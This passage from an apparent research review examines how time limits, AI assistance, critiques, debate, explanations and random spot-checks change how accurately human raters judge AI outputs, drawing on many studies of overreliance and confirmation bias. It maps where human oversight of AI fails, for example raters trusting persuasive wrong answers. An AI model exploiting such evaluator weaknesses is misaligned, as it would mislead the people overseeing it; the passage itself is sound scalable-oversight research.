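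Accuracy under a time limit also depends on practice. Accuracy in the timed version rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed the same and the writers were getting better feedback on how to defeat skimmers. Pang and colleagues think the readers had found better ways to search. A rater's accuracy in their first week on a task may be a poor guide to their later accuracy under the same time limit.

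These readers saw no argument for a wrong answer. The experiment had only two conditions, so it's unclear where accuracy rises between 45 seconds and a full reading.

### Sixty, ninety and 120 seconds

Several of the same researchers then tested intermediate time limits and added arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues took questions from a draft of the same dataset and kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each. They hired 14 writers to argue for one answer or the other in at most 500 characters, with up to three supporting snippets from the passage. Judges then saw the passage alone, with the snippets, or with both the snippets and the arguments.

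During the writing phase, a pilot group of 55 judges worked under time limits that changed between rounds. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several judges who saw arguments said this was too short, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. Accuracy rose very little. In the third round, the researchers allowed 120 seconds for half of the questions and 90 for the rest.

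The extra time made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the passage gained the most, and accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Parrish and colleagues concluded that reading time probably didn't explain the results for judges who saw arguments. They accepted that 120 seconds might still be too short, but in that case they would have expected more variation between workers.

This is weak evidence for a ceiling because all three limits were so short. The passages were about 5,000 words long. At 240 words a minute, a judge could read about 5% of a passage in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. The arguments and snippets could run to nearly 400 words, and reading them would leave about 20 seconds of the two minutes for the passage itself. At every limit, a judge could at best search the passage for a few phrases.

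The main experiment had 194 judges and a 90-second limit. Judges who saw only the passage were right about 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Readers with no time limit were right more than 90% of the time on the same kind of question, even with four options instead of two. Accuracy barely changes between one minute and two, so it must rise a lot somewhere between two minutes and a full reading. We'd expect this if accuracy rises in jumps, with judges finding what they can by keyword search in the first minute and improving again only after they have read the story.

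This reasoning works for judges who saw only the passage. If judges also read an argument for the wrong answer, a full reading of the passage might raise their accuracy in the same way, or the argument might still mislead some of them. Parrish and colleagues didn't test this.

Judges in the main experiment often didn't use all the time they had. Their median time was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with snippets and 57 with arguments, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. Their pay may explain why they stopped early, even if more time would have made them more accurate. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a right answer. A judge who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds per question earned $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents per half-minute. For a judge who could move on to another question, an extra half-minute was worth it only if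 it raised the chance of a right answer by at least 34 percentage points.

### From one second to unlimited time

Very few studies have given people different time limits for judging AI output. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the only recent one that assigned the limits at random, and it tested only images. The researchers showed 450 AI-generated images and 149 real photographs to 50,444 people online, who made about 750,000 judgments of whether an image was real. The time limit was how long each image stayed on the screen.

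| Time on screen | Accuracy on AI-generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Accuracy on real photographs levelled off by five seconds. The later gains on AI images probably didn't come from people becoming more inclined to call any image fake, since that would have lowered their accuracy on the real ones.

The simple time–accuracy curve fits these results badly. A curve that starts at 50%, reaches 72% after one second and levels off at 82% would already be at 82% after five seconds, but people were only 77% accurate by then. They seem to have formed a quick impression and then searched more slowly for flaws such as a distorted hand or an impossible shadow. If people check text in a similar way, testing them at a few short time limits would mostly measure their quick impressions.

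After one second, people did worse than guessing on 43% of the AI images. That share fell to 17% after 20 seconds and stayed there with unlimited time. These results suggest that extra time helped with many of the misleading images, but most people still misjudged the rest however long they chose to look.

That share would probably be lower for a random set of AI images from the same period, because Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept the ones they couldn't immediately recognise as fake. Participants with unlimited time could leave an image after a few seconds, so their results don't show what they would have noticed after ten minutes. Newer image models presumably make fewer visible mistakes.

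*Offloading Score* (2026) gave coders much longer, either one hour or four, to build web applications with AI tools of their choice, with 20 people in each group. The researchers wanted to measure how heavily the coders relied on AI, not how accurately they judged its work. Nobody seems to have tested evaluators of AI-written proofs, programs or research reports under a range of time limits from minutes to hours, though the choice between the two readings matters most for such work.

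### Deadlines and AI advice

Time pressure can also change which mistakes people make. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The best medicine earned one point, any other that worked earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. Some participants had no help, while others saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation, either before answering or after giving a first answer that they could change.

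The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of flawed recommendations (second-best or wrong) that a participant followed, which is close to an evaluator's false positive rate.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session. The other recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time was up, but people could keep working on the puzzle.

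| Help from the AI | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without help, people who worked about twice as fast scored 15 points lower. Because the researchers assigned the timers at random, the loss came from time pressure, not differences in ability. The group without help was small, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

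When the advice came first, the deadline lowered the average score by only three points, but people followed flawed advice much more often, which added about seven flawed answers per 100 puzzles. Most of this increase did not show up in the average score because many of the copied answers still earned half a point, and because people in a hurry also benefited from copying good advice. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the deadline did almost no harm.

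The puzzles were also unusual because all the information needed to solve them was on the screen. Participants needed patience but no special knowledge, so they could probably reach high accuracy with enough time. Someone checking a claim in a field they don't know might gain much less from extra time.

Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment suggests that hurrying can become a habit. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. After a shift with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them. People without AI help averaged 63 seconds per puzzle in shifts without timers and 41 seconds in shifts with them, and their scores were almost identical, at 58% and 59% respectively.

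Raters used to a quota may therefore keep rushing for a while after a developer relaxes it. For the same reason, an experiment that gives the same people longer and longer limits could underestimate the benefit of extra time. The pilot judges in Parrish's experiment all started with 60 seconds and only later had 90 or 120, so their early habits may partly explain why the extra time helped so little.

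Deadlines can affect specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced their own correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI.

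The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The effect is modest, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that other researchers have found people relying less on automation when time is short. A deadline probably pushes people towards whatever is quickest, which depends on the task.

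### Time that evaluators choose for themselves

Most studies of evaluators don't assign time limits. They record how long each person took and compare the times with the verdicts, which can be badly misleading because people slow down when a judgment is hard.

Suppose an evaluator spends two minutes on each easy program and is right 90% of the time. They spend ten minutes on each hard program and are right 70% of the time, but would have been right only 55% of the time if they had stopped after two minutes. In the records, longer judgments would be less accurate, even though the extra eight minutes raised accuracy on hard programs by 15 percentage points. Time can also look more helpful than it is, because careful people tend to take longer and some of their accuracy may come from care or knowledge.

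Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which were wrong. Each worker saw the same ten tables and decided whether the figure beside each was correct. The researchers set no time limit and scored only the last seven tables.

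Workers who took longer over the whole task were no more accurate, with a correlation below 0.04, and right and wrong verdicts both took 55 seconds on average. But when Beck and colleagues ran a regression that held constant the experimental condition and the workers' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors.

Slower workers also rejected more correct figures, so part of the difference arose because they were more suspicious. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look for longer may start to see errors that aren't there, but they say this explanation should be treated with caution.

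Everyone saw the same tables, so differences in difficulty can't explain why some workers were slower than others. The overall correlation is probably weak because the slower workers included both careful people and people who were confused or distracted. Difficulty did affect how long people spent on each table, though. After the researchers excluded two tables with exceptionally low accuracy, people tended to spend slightly longer on tables that they got wrong more often.

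Other data on self-chosen time show mixed results. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether pieces of content were true and whether an AI had made them. Answers that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time and about origin 56.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% and 47.8% for faster answers. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because they didn't adjust for each person giving several answers.

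Likewise, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that 165 people were right 53.76% of the time after an average of about seven seconds per image. Quick answers were close to guessing, and slower ones were more accurate. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide and, if anything, deferred to wrong AI advice more often. The stakes may have made them both slower and more anxious to have the AI's support. None of these three studies randomly assigned how much time people had, so they can't show how an extra minute would have affected accuracy.

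### When half an hour isn't enough

Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One table's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged that table correctly, far fewer than if they had guessed.

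These results look like a ceiling, though the first may not be one. The reporting rules were at the bottom of every screen, and workers spent less than a minute on a typical table. With ten minutes, some might have worked out how to apply the rules. The result for the table about purchased electricity is more likely to be a ceiling, because crowd workers would have had to learn accounting that the task didn't teach.

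The strongest evidence that extra time raises accuracy only so far comes from people who had much longer. In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked specialists to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely.

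After half an hour of research, these capable non-specialists scored about nine points above chance, while specialists scored 40 points above it. A rater with the same gap in knowledge and a three-minute limit would presumably do little better than guessing. The question writers had an incentive to write questions that non-specialists would get wrong, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions in these fields. Specialists scored only 65%, which suggests that some questions were flawed or that specialists make many mistakes on them.

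Even this doesn't quite rule out slow learning, because there is only one average time and the non-specialists chose when to stop. If their accuracy started at 25% and followed the time–accuracy curve towards the specialists' 65%, then reaching 34% after 30 minutes would imply a τ of about two hours, and they would need about four hours per question to reach 60%. An experiment that randomly assigned them half an hour, two hours or a full day could settle the matter, but it would be expensive at specialist wages. Four hours per question would be close to the practical limit anyway for anyone who needs thousands of judgments.

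GPQA's participants answered questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers. An evaluator who has a model's full solution can check its steps, look up the facts it relies on and perhaps find a contradiction, which could be much easier than solving the problem from scratch. But a well-written wrong solution could also mislead them. GPQA's result is therefore good evidence that some knowledge takes far longer than half an hour to acquire, but weaker evidence about how well someone without that knowledge could check a solution.

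## What tools and AI help do to the time and accuracy of checking

A developer who can't give evaluators more time per output, or find more knowledgeable evaluators, can give them help instead. This could be a list of possible errors, a chatbot to question or a set of search results, but the evaluator still makes the judgment. On the time–accuracy curve, help that speeds up checking shortens τ, and help that supplies knowledge the evaluator lacks raises the ceiling. Help can also make evaluators more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it.

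Researchers need to measure time as well as accuracy to know which of these happened. Output B from the earlier example, the long program, has a ceiling of 95% and a τ of 20 minutes. An unaided evaluator would be right about it 56% of the time after three minutes and 62% after six. If an assistant raised accuracy by five points but also doubled the time people spent from three minutes to six, it would have helped no more than three extra minutes of unaided checking.

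### Written critiques and debate

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique can point a checker to one particular sentence, and deciding whether that sentence is wrong usually takes much less time than searching a whole document for errors.

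The saving depends on how often the critique is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also mention a trade-off, in which a critic that reports more of the real bugs tends to invent more too. If a programmer needs two minutes to check each reported bug, a critique with one real bug and four invented ones would take all ten minutes that Wen's programmers had.

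In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates with quotations that software had matched against the source text. This meant judges didn't have to spend time checking whether a quotation was real, although it could still be out of context. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

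Debate seems to help people who lack information more than people who lack time. According to Jain and colleagues, it has helped when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, but has helped little otherwise. The judges in Parrish's experiment could search the passage themselves, and reading arguments for both answers made them slightly faster but no more accurate.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also an easy standard to beat. In practice, a developer's model would argue for whichever answer it rated more likely, so if it were right 75% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be too. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using any special method did better than judges who only consulted a frontier model of this kind.

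### A chat assistant and five minutes

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested the simplest form of help, a chatbot that people could question however they liked. The chatbot was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters. Five people had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story. Another five had no time limit on questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school, university and professional subjects. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

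| Who answered | Exam questions, no time limit | Long stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (exams, estimated) or untimed readers (stories) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot almost certainly sped up checking on the stories. Readers without a time limit get these questions right, and with the chatbot, people regained 28 of the 45 points they had lost to the time limit. Participants asked it for a quotation containing the answer, then looked up the quotation in the story. When it paraphrased, they searched the story for unusual words from its answer. Both methods let them check an answer without reading the whole story.

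On the exam questions, people had all the time they wanted, so the extra 18 points seem to reflect a rise in the highest accuracy they could reach. The main results report that conversations averaged 11 turns, but not how many minutes they took. Confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a larger gain than in accuracy. When the group's combined verdict was at the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

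The experiment favoured the chatbot in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn how to question the model effectively. Bowman and colleagues also left out the strongest person in each group because they wanted to study people who needed help. The person excluded from the story task scored 89% in five minutes without the chatbot, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers suspected a talent for speed-reading but couldn't rule out cheating.

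### Knowledge that the model lacked

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and offered a less hopeful explanation for the exam result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. A team can outscore both of its members this way without anyone judging whether the model's answers are right. In both the original data and a replication, people who exchanged more than one turn with the chatbot were significantly less likely to answer correctly.

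A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. If k is the share they knew, their accuracy without help was

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

which gives a k of 43%. If they then copied the model on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably weaker on questions that people didn't know, while participants could sometimes get better answers out of it by asking again.

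The same calculation for the stories gives 72.0%, about five points below the measured 76.8%. People seem to have also done some checking of their own there, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the simple rule doesn't explain the reading result.

The evidence from conversation length is weaker than it looks, because people probably talked longer about questions they found hard. Long conversations could therefore go with wrong answers even if talking helped. But if the simple rule does explain the exam gains, those gains will shrink as models improve, because an evaluator who only fills gaps in a model's knowledge can't help a model that already knows everything the evaluator knows.

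### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions where people were unlikely to know more than the model. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

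In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each one. They gave a first answer, questioned an older OpenAI model as much as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

People were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, often because they caught it contradicting itself. But they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though it did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. A £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no detectable difference.

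The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

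| Group | People | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 53 | 74% | 4 points |
| Model's answer and research questions | 53 | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The group sizes of 53 assume the 106 freelancers were split evenly. The research questions didn't help, and in the first wave of 67 participants they were linked to slightly lower accuracy. Poor questions may be the reason, as experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

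Twenty minutes of research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, even in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

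The ten people who saw no AI answer had the same average accuracy, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. If the model's answers had made no difference, the chance of the two best scores both coming from the group of ten would be about 0.7%. The group was small and separately recruited, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answer pulls both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own accuracy. If it does, a developer who shows the answer to the best evaluators may be limiting how accurate they can be.

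### Fact-checking with AI help

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. Their 1,918 test sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users, and a more carefully trained group of raters had labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

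The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these. Ten groups of about 72 people each judged the sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output.

| Help shown | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
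| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely rose. Search results and quotations were the only help that raised overall accuracy significantly. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when people saw arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate". This version had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and people may have ignored it.

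All nine kinds of help made people slower. Search results without selected quotations slowed them the most and barely changed accuracy. Selected quotations also added a lot of time, perhaps because people opened the linked pages. In a follow-up with quotations, 264 people each judged about 15 sentences an hour.

Some of the six-point gain from quotations could therefore have come from the extra time. A test with bonus pay suggests that time wasn't the whole explanation. People without AI help worked more slowly when they could earn a bonus, but their accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which could have been chance. A better test would have given an unassisted group as much time as the group with quotations.

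When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, quotations no longer made people more accurate. Accuracy without help on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing raters the full output with a confidence score lowered it to 70.0%. The quotations may have made up for search skills that the raters later gained through practice. If so, the quotations only helped them reach a level of accuracy they could have reached anyway.

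### Fewer corrections where they matter

A larger trial found the same pattern outside fact-checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The judgments included whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers combined three people's verdicts on each item.

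The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the helping model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
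| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller parts | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they caught far fewer of the model's mistakes. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on about 13 of every 100 items without help and about 7 with it. Help had a similar effect on safety checks, where people misjudged 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's.

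Offering several answers didn't prevent this. On two of the tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Presumably the same features that led Sonnet to the wrong answer also misled them.

Shi and colleagues didn't treat these comparisons as causal, and the results varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's possible answers lowered it by 26 points on a fact-checking set, where the assistants couldn't search the web. The platform recorded how long each judgment took, but the comparison of the two kinds of help covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether people gave up accuracy for speed.

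### When checking is worth the effort

People may follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth their while. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain overreliance as a choice between costs and benefits. In a simple version, someone checks an answer when

g · B > w · t

where g is how much checking would raise their chance of being right, B is what they gain from being right, w is the value of a minute of their time and t is the number of minutes that checking takes. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes t small enough. So does a larger reward, up to the point where the evaluator can't tell right from wrong however hard they try and g is close to zero.

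Recchia's second experiment fits this account. In its second wave, people earned $15 for each correct answer and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did. Their basic pay was $17.50 for about 20 minutes, or 87.5 cents a minute. Someone who valued their time at that rate would spend another five minutes only if it raised their chance of being right by at least 29 percentage points.

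The cost–benefit account, which explains why people don't bother to check, fits the bonus test by Jain and colleagues less well. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. They slowed down, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed it when it was wrong. This could be because a fixed target gives people who expect to miss it little reason to try harder. But the raters may also have spent the extra time reading the AI's reasoning without learning anything that exposed its mistakes, and the cost–benefit account doesn't explain that kind of failure.

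An explanation makes checking easier only if it gives the evaluator something they can confirm faster than they could do the task themselves, such as a quotation to look up or an input that makes a program crash. Most explanations don't do this. For example, checking an argument from legal principles takes legal knowledge, and an evaluator with that knowledge could often have answered the question without the argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fok and Weld (2024) argue that AI help improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify.

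Experiments with explanations mostly bear this out. According to Bowman and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that simple explanations generally made people trust an AI too much and lowered the joint performance of people and AI. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. The explanations saved time because people checked less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

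One remedy is to show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes such an interface for food scientists who question a chatbot connected to a database of research findings. In an earlier version, five test users tended to settle on the chatbot's answer, trust the tables of evidence too readily and have trouble tracing errors back to the search. When one asked why spinach is good for gout, for example, the system's list of recognised terms included gout but not spinach, so an attentive user could see that it hadn't searched for spinach.

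Six food scientists then used the new interface in a qualitative study, which can't show whether it made them faster or more accurate. They found some errors by comparing the evidence with what they already knew, but they had no way to notice a fact that was missing from both. Better presentation can shorten the search for errors, but it can't help people notice these omissions.

### Many small checks

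Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators with limited effort available can sometimes do better with many small checks than with one large one. A reviewer may not have enough attention to verify a long proof in a single pass, but can easily compare two entries in a table. The argument draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak verifier can test the claims of a powerful prover by asking it questions.

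Suppose an AI system writes a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. They pick a requirement at random, ask the AI for the relevant entries and compare them with the original records. If the check fails, they reject the schedule. If it passes, they repeat this with another random requirement until they have enough evidence to accept the schedule.

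Let ρ (rho) be the chance that a properly executed check exposes a false claim, and let c now stand for the chance that the reviewer executes a check properly. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is at most

(1 − cρ)ⁿ

The reviewer accepts once this number falls below the error rate they are willing to tolerate. If a is the chance that the AI gives an adequate answer to each question, a true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least

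(a · c)ⁿ

Each extra check makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Spreading a fixed amount of effort over more checks also leaves less for each, which can lower c.

Checking a matrix multiplication shows how large this trade-off can be. A reviewer can use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, instead of redoing the whole calculation. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so ρ is 0.5. The table covers the case where the AI always answers adequately and the reviewer wants to accept a wrong product no more than 5% of the time.

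| Chance of executing each check properly | Checks needed | Correct products wrongly rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 23% |
| 90% | 6 | 47% |

These are worst cases, because the formulas assume that every slip makes the checker accept a false claim or reject a true one. Even so, small slips lead to much more rejected correct work than accepted errors. A developer collecting ratings for training might tolerate that, but a mathematician deciding whether to believe a proof might not.

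Small random checks don't always save effort. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, checking a requirement at random finds the error one time in 20. A reviewer who made no mistakes would need 59 independent random checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, but only 20 checks to cover every requirement once. Random checks save effort when an error shows up in many places, as it does in Freivalds' check. They are harder to use on an AI-written research report, where a false assumption can sit in a single sentence and nobody can list everything that has to be true.

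Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, with one language model defending answers and another questioning it. They used difficult questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, it rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. No human reviewers took part, so these results don't measure how reliably people carry out small checks, which is the quantity the table depends on most.

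Experiments with people have been discouraging so far. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In Shi's trial, Gemini also split the work into smaller parts, but on one dataset it had already filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Neither experiment had people draw checks at random from a complete list and compare them with fixed records, as the theory requires.

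## The length of an output and the pace of checking

Zhang and colleagues propose small random checks because a reviewer often can't verify a long output in one pass. Length can lead to wrong judgments in three ways. A longer output takes more time to read, so a reviewer with a fixed time limit gives each sentence less attention. If the longer output contains no more errors than a shorter one, the reviewer has to search more text to find an error. Reviewers may also prefer longer answers, whether or not they are correct. The first two problems make a correct judgment take longer, but a preference for length can mislead even a reviewer who has plenty of time.

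### More to read

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) recorded how long people took to rate AI models' answers to questions about climate change. The 32 raters all had a degree in a field related to climate. The answers were usually three to five sentences long. Raters first read the question and answer and confirmed that they understood them. They then rated the answer's presentation, such as its clarity and tone, and finally its content, including its accuracy and completeness.

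Raters took longer to rate content than presentation, perhaps partly because they had more to read at that stage, usually including a GPT-4 critique with quotations from Wikipedia. They probably didn't check many facts, since accuracy was the quickest of the content ratings. The researchers let them look something up quickly but told them to choose "I don't know" instead of doing research. Hardly any rating took more than a minute.

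Low ratings took longer than high ones. Raters who disagreed that an answer was accurate or complete had to pick a problem from a list, which explains some of the difference. But strong approval was also quicker than a neutral rating, and neither required that extra step. If a developer pays the same amount for every answer, raters would earn more per hour by approving answers than by finding fault.

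The effect of length is harder to see in these data. Reading and understanding the answer took longer than rating its presentation for most models, but not for davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. Bulian and colleagues suggest that its answers were often shorter and so quicker to read. But its answers averaged about 71 words, compared with 58 for davinci-003, which didn't show the same pattern. Davinci-002 also had the worst presentation scores, and low scores take longer to give, so the exception may come from slower ratings instead of faster reading.

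*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer timings for longer texts. The researchers studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports everything in it. In one test, the summaries described science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. People checked 100 clauses from the summaries, and the researchers had planted an error, such as a wrong name or a reversed meaning, in 50 of them. Some people saw the relevant sentences highlighted in the story.

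| Highlighting in the story | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The first few clauses took almost three times as long as a typical one, because people were still learning the story. Highlighting helped only at that stage. Checking a long output therefore takes a fixed amount of time to learn the source, plus a smaller amount for each further claim. Untimed readers of the QuALITY stories also had to learn a passage only once to answer 20 questions about it. Learning the source probably takes longer than these times suggest, since reading 5,200 words takes about 22 minutes at a typical speed, but five clauses at 116 seconds each add up to less than ten minutes.

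False claims can also take longer to check than true ones. A checker can confirm a true clause by finding one passage that supports it, but has to search the whole story to be sure that nothing supports a false one. In a questionnaire, people who had judged these summaries said they often searched for keywords in such cases, and most thought it necessary to read the whole document first.

A 24-word summary contains two or three clauses, so at 41 seconds per clause, people checked about 12 to 17 words a minute. At that pace, an AI-written report of 5,000 words would take five to seven hours to check. Some of its sentences would need no checking, but its claims would probably rest on many different sources, so the evaluator would have to repeat the fixed part of the work many times. The most direct evidence would be a count of the errors that experts catch in long AI-written reports, along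 with the minutes they spent, but such counts are hard to find.

### Clause by clause or all at once

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that people judged the long summaries in only 44. In 37 of those 44, people gave one overall verdict on each summary or pair of summaries. Twenty papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive.

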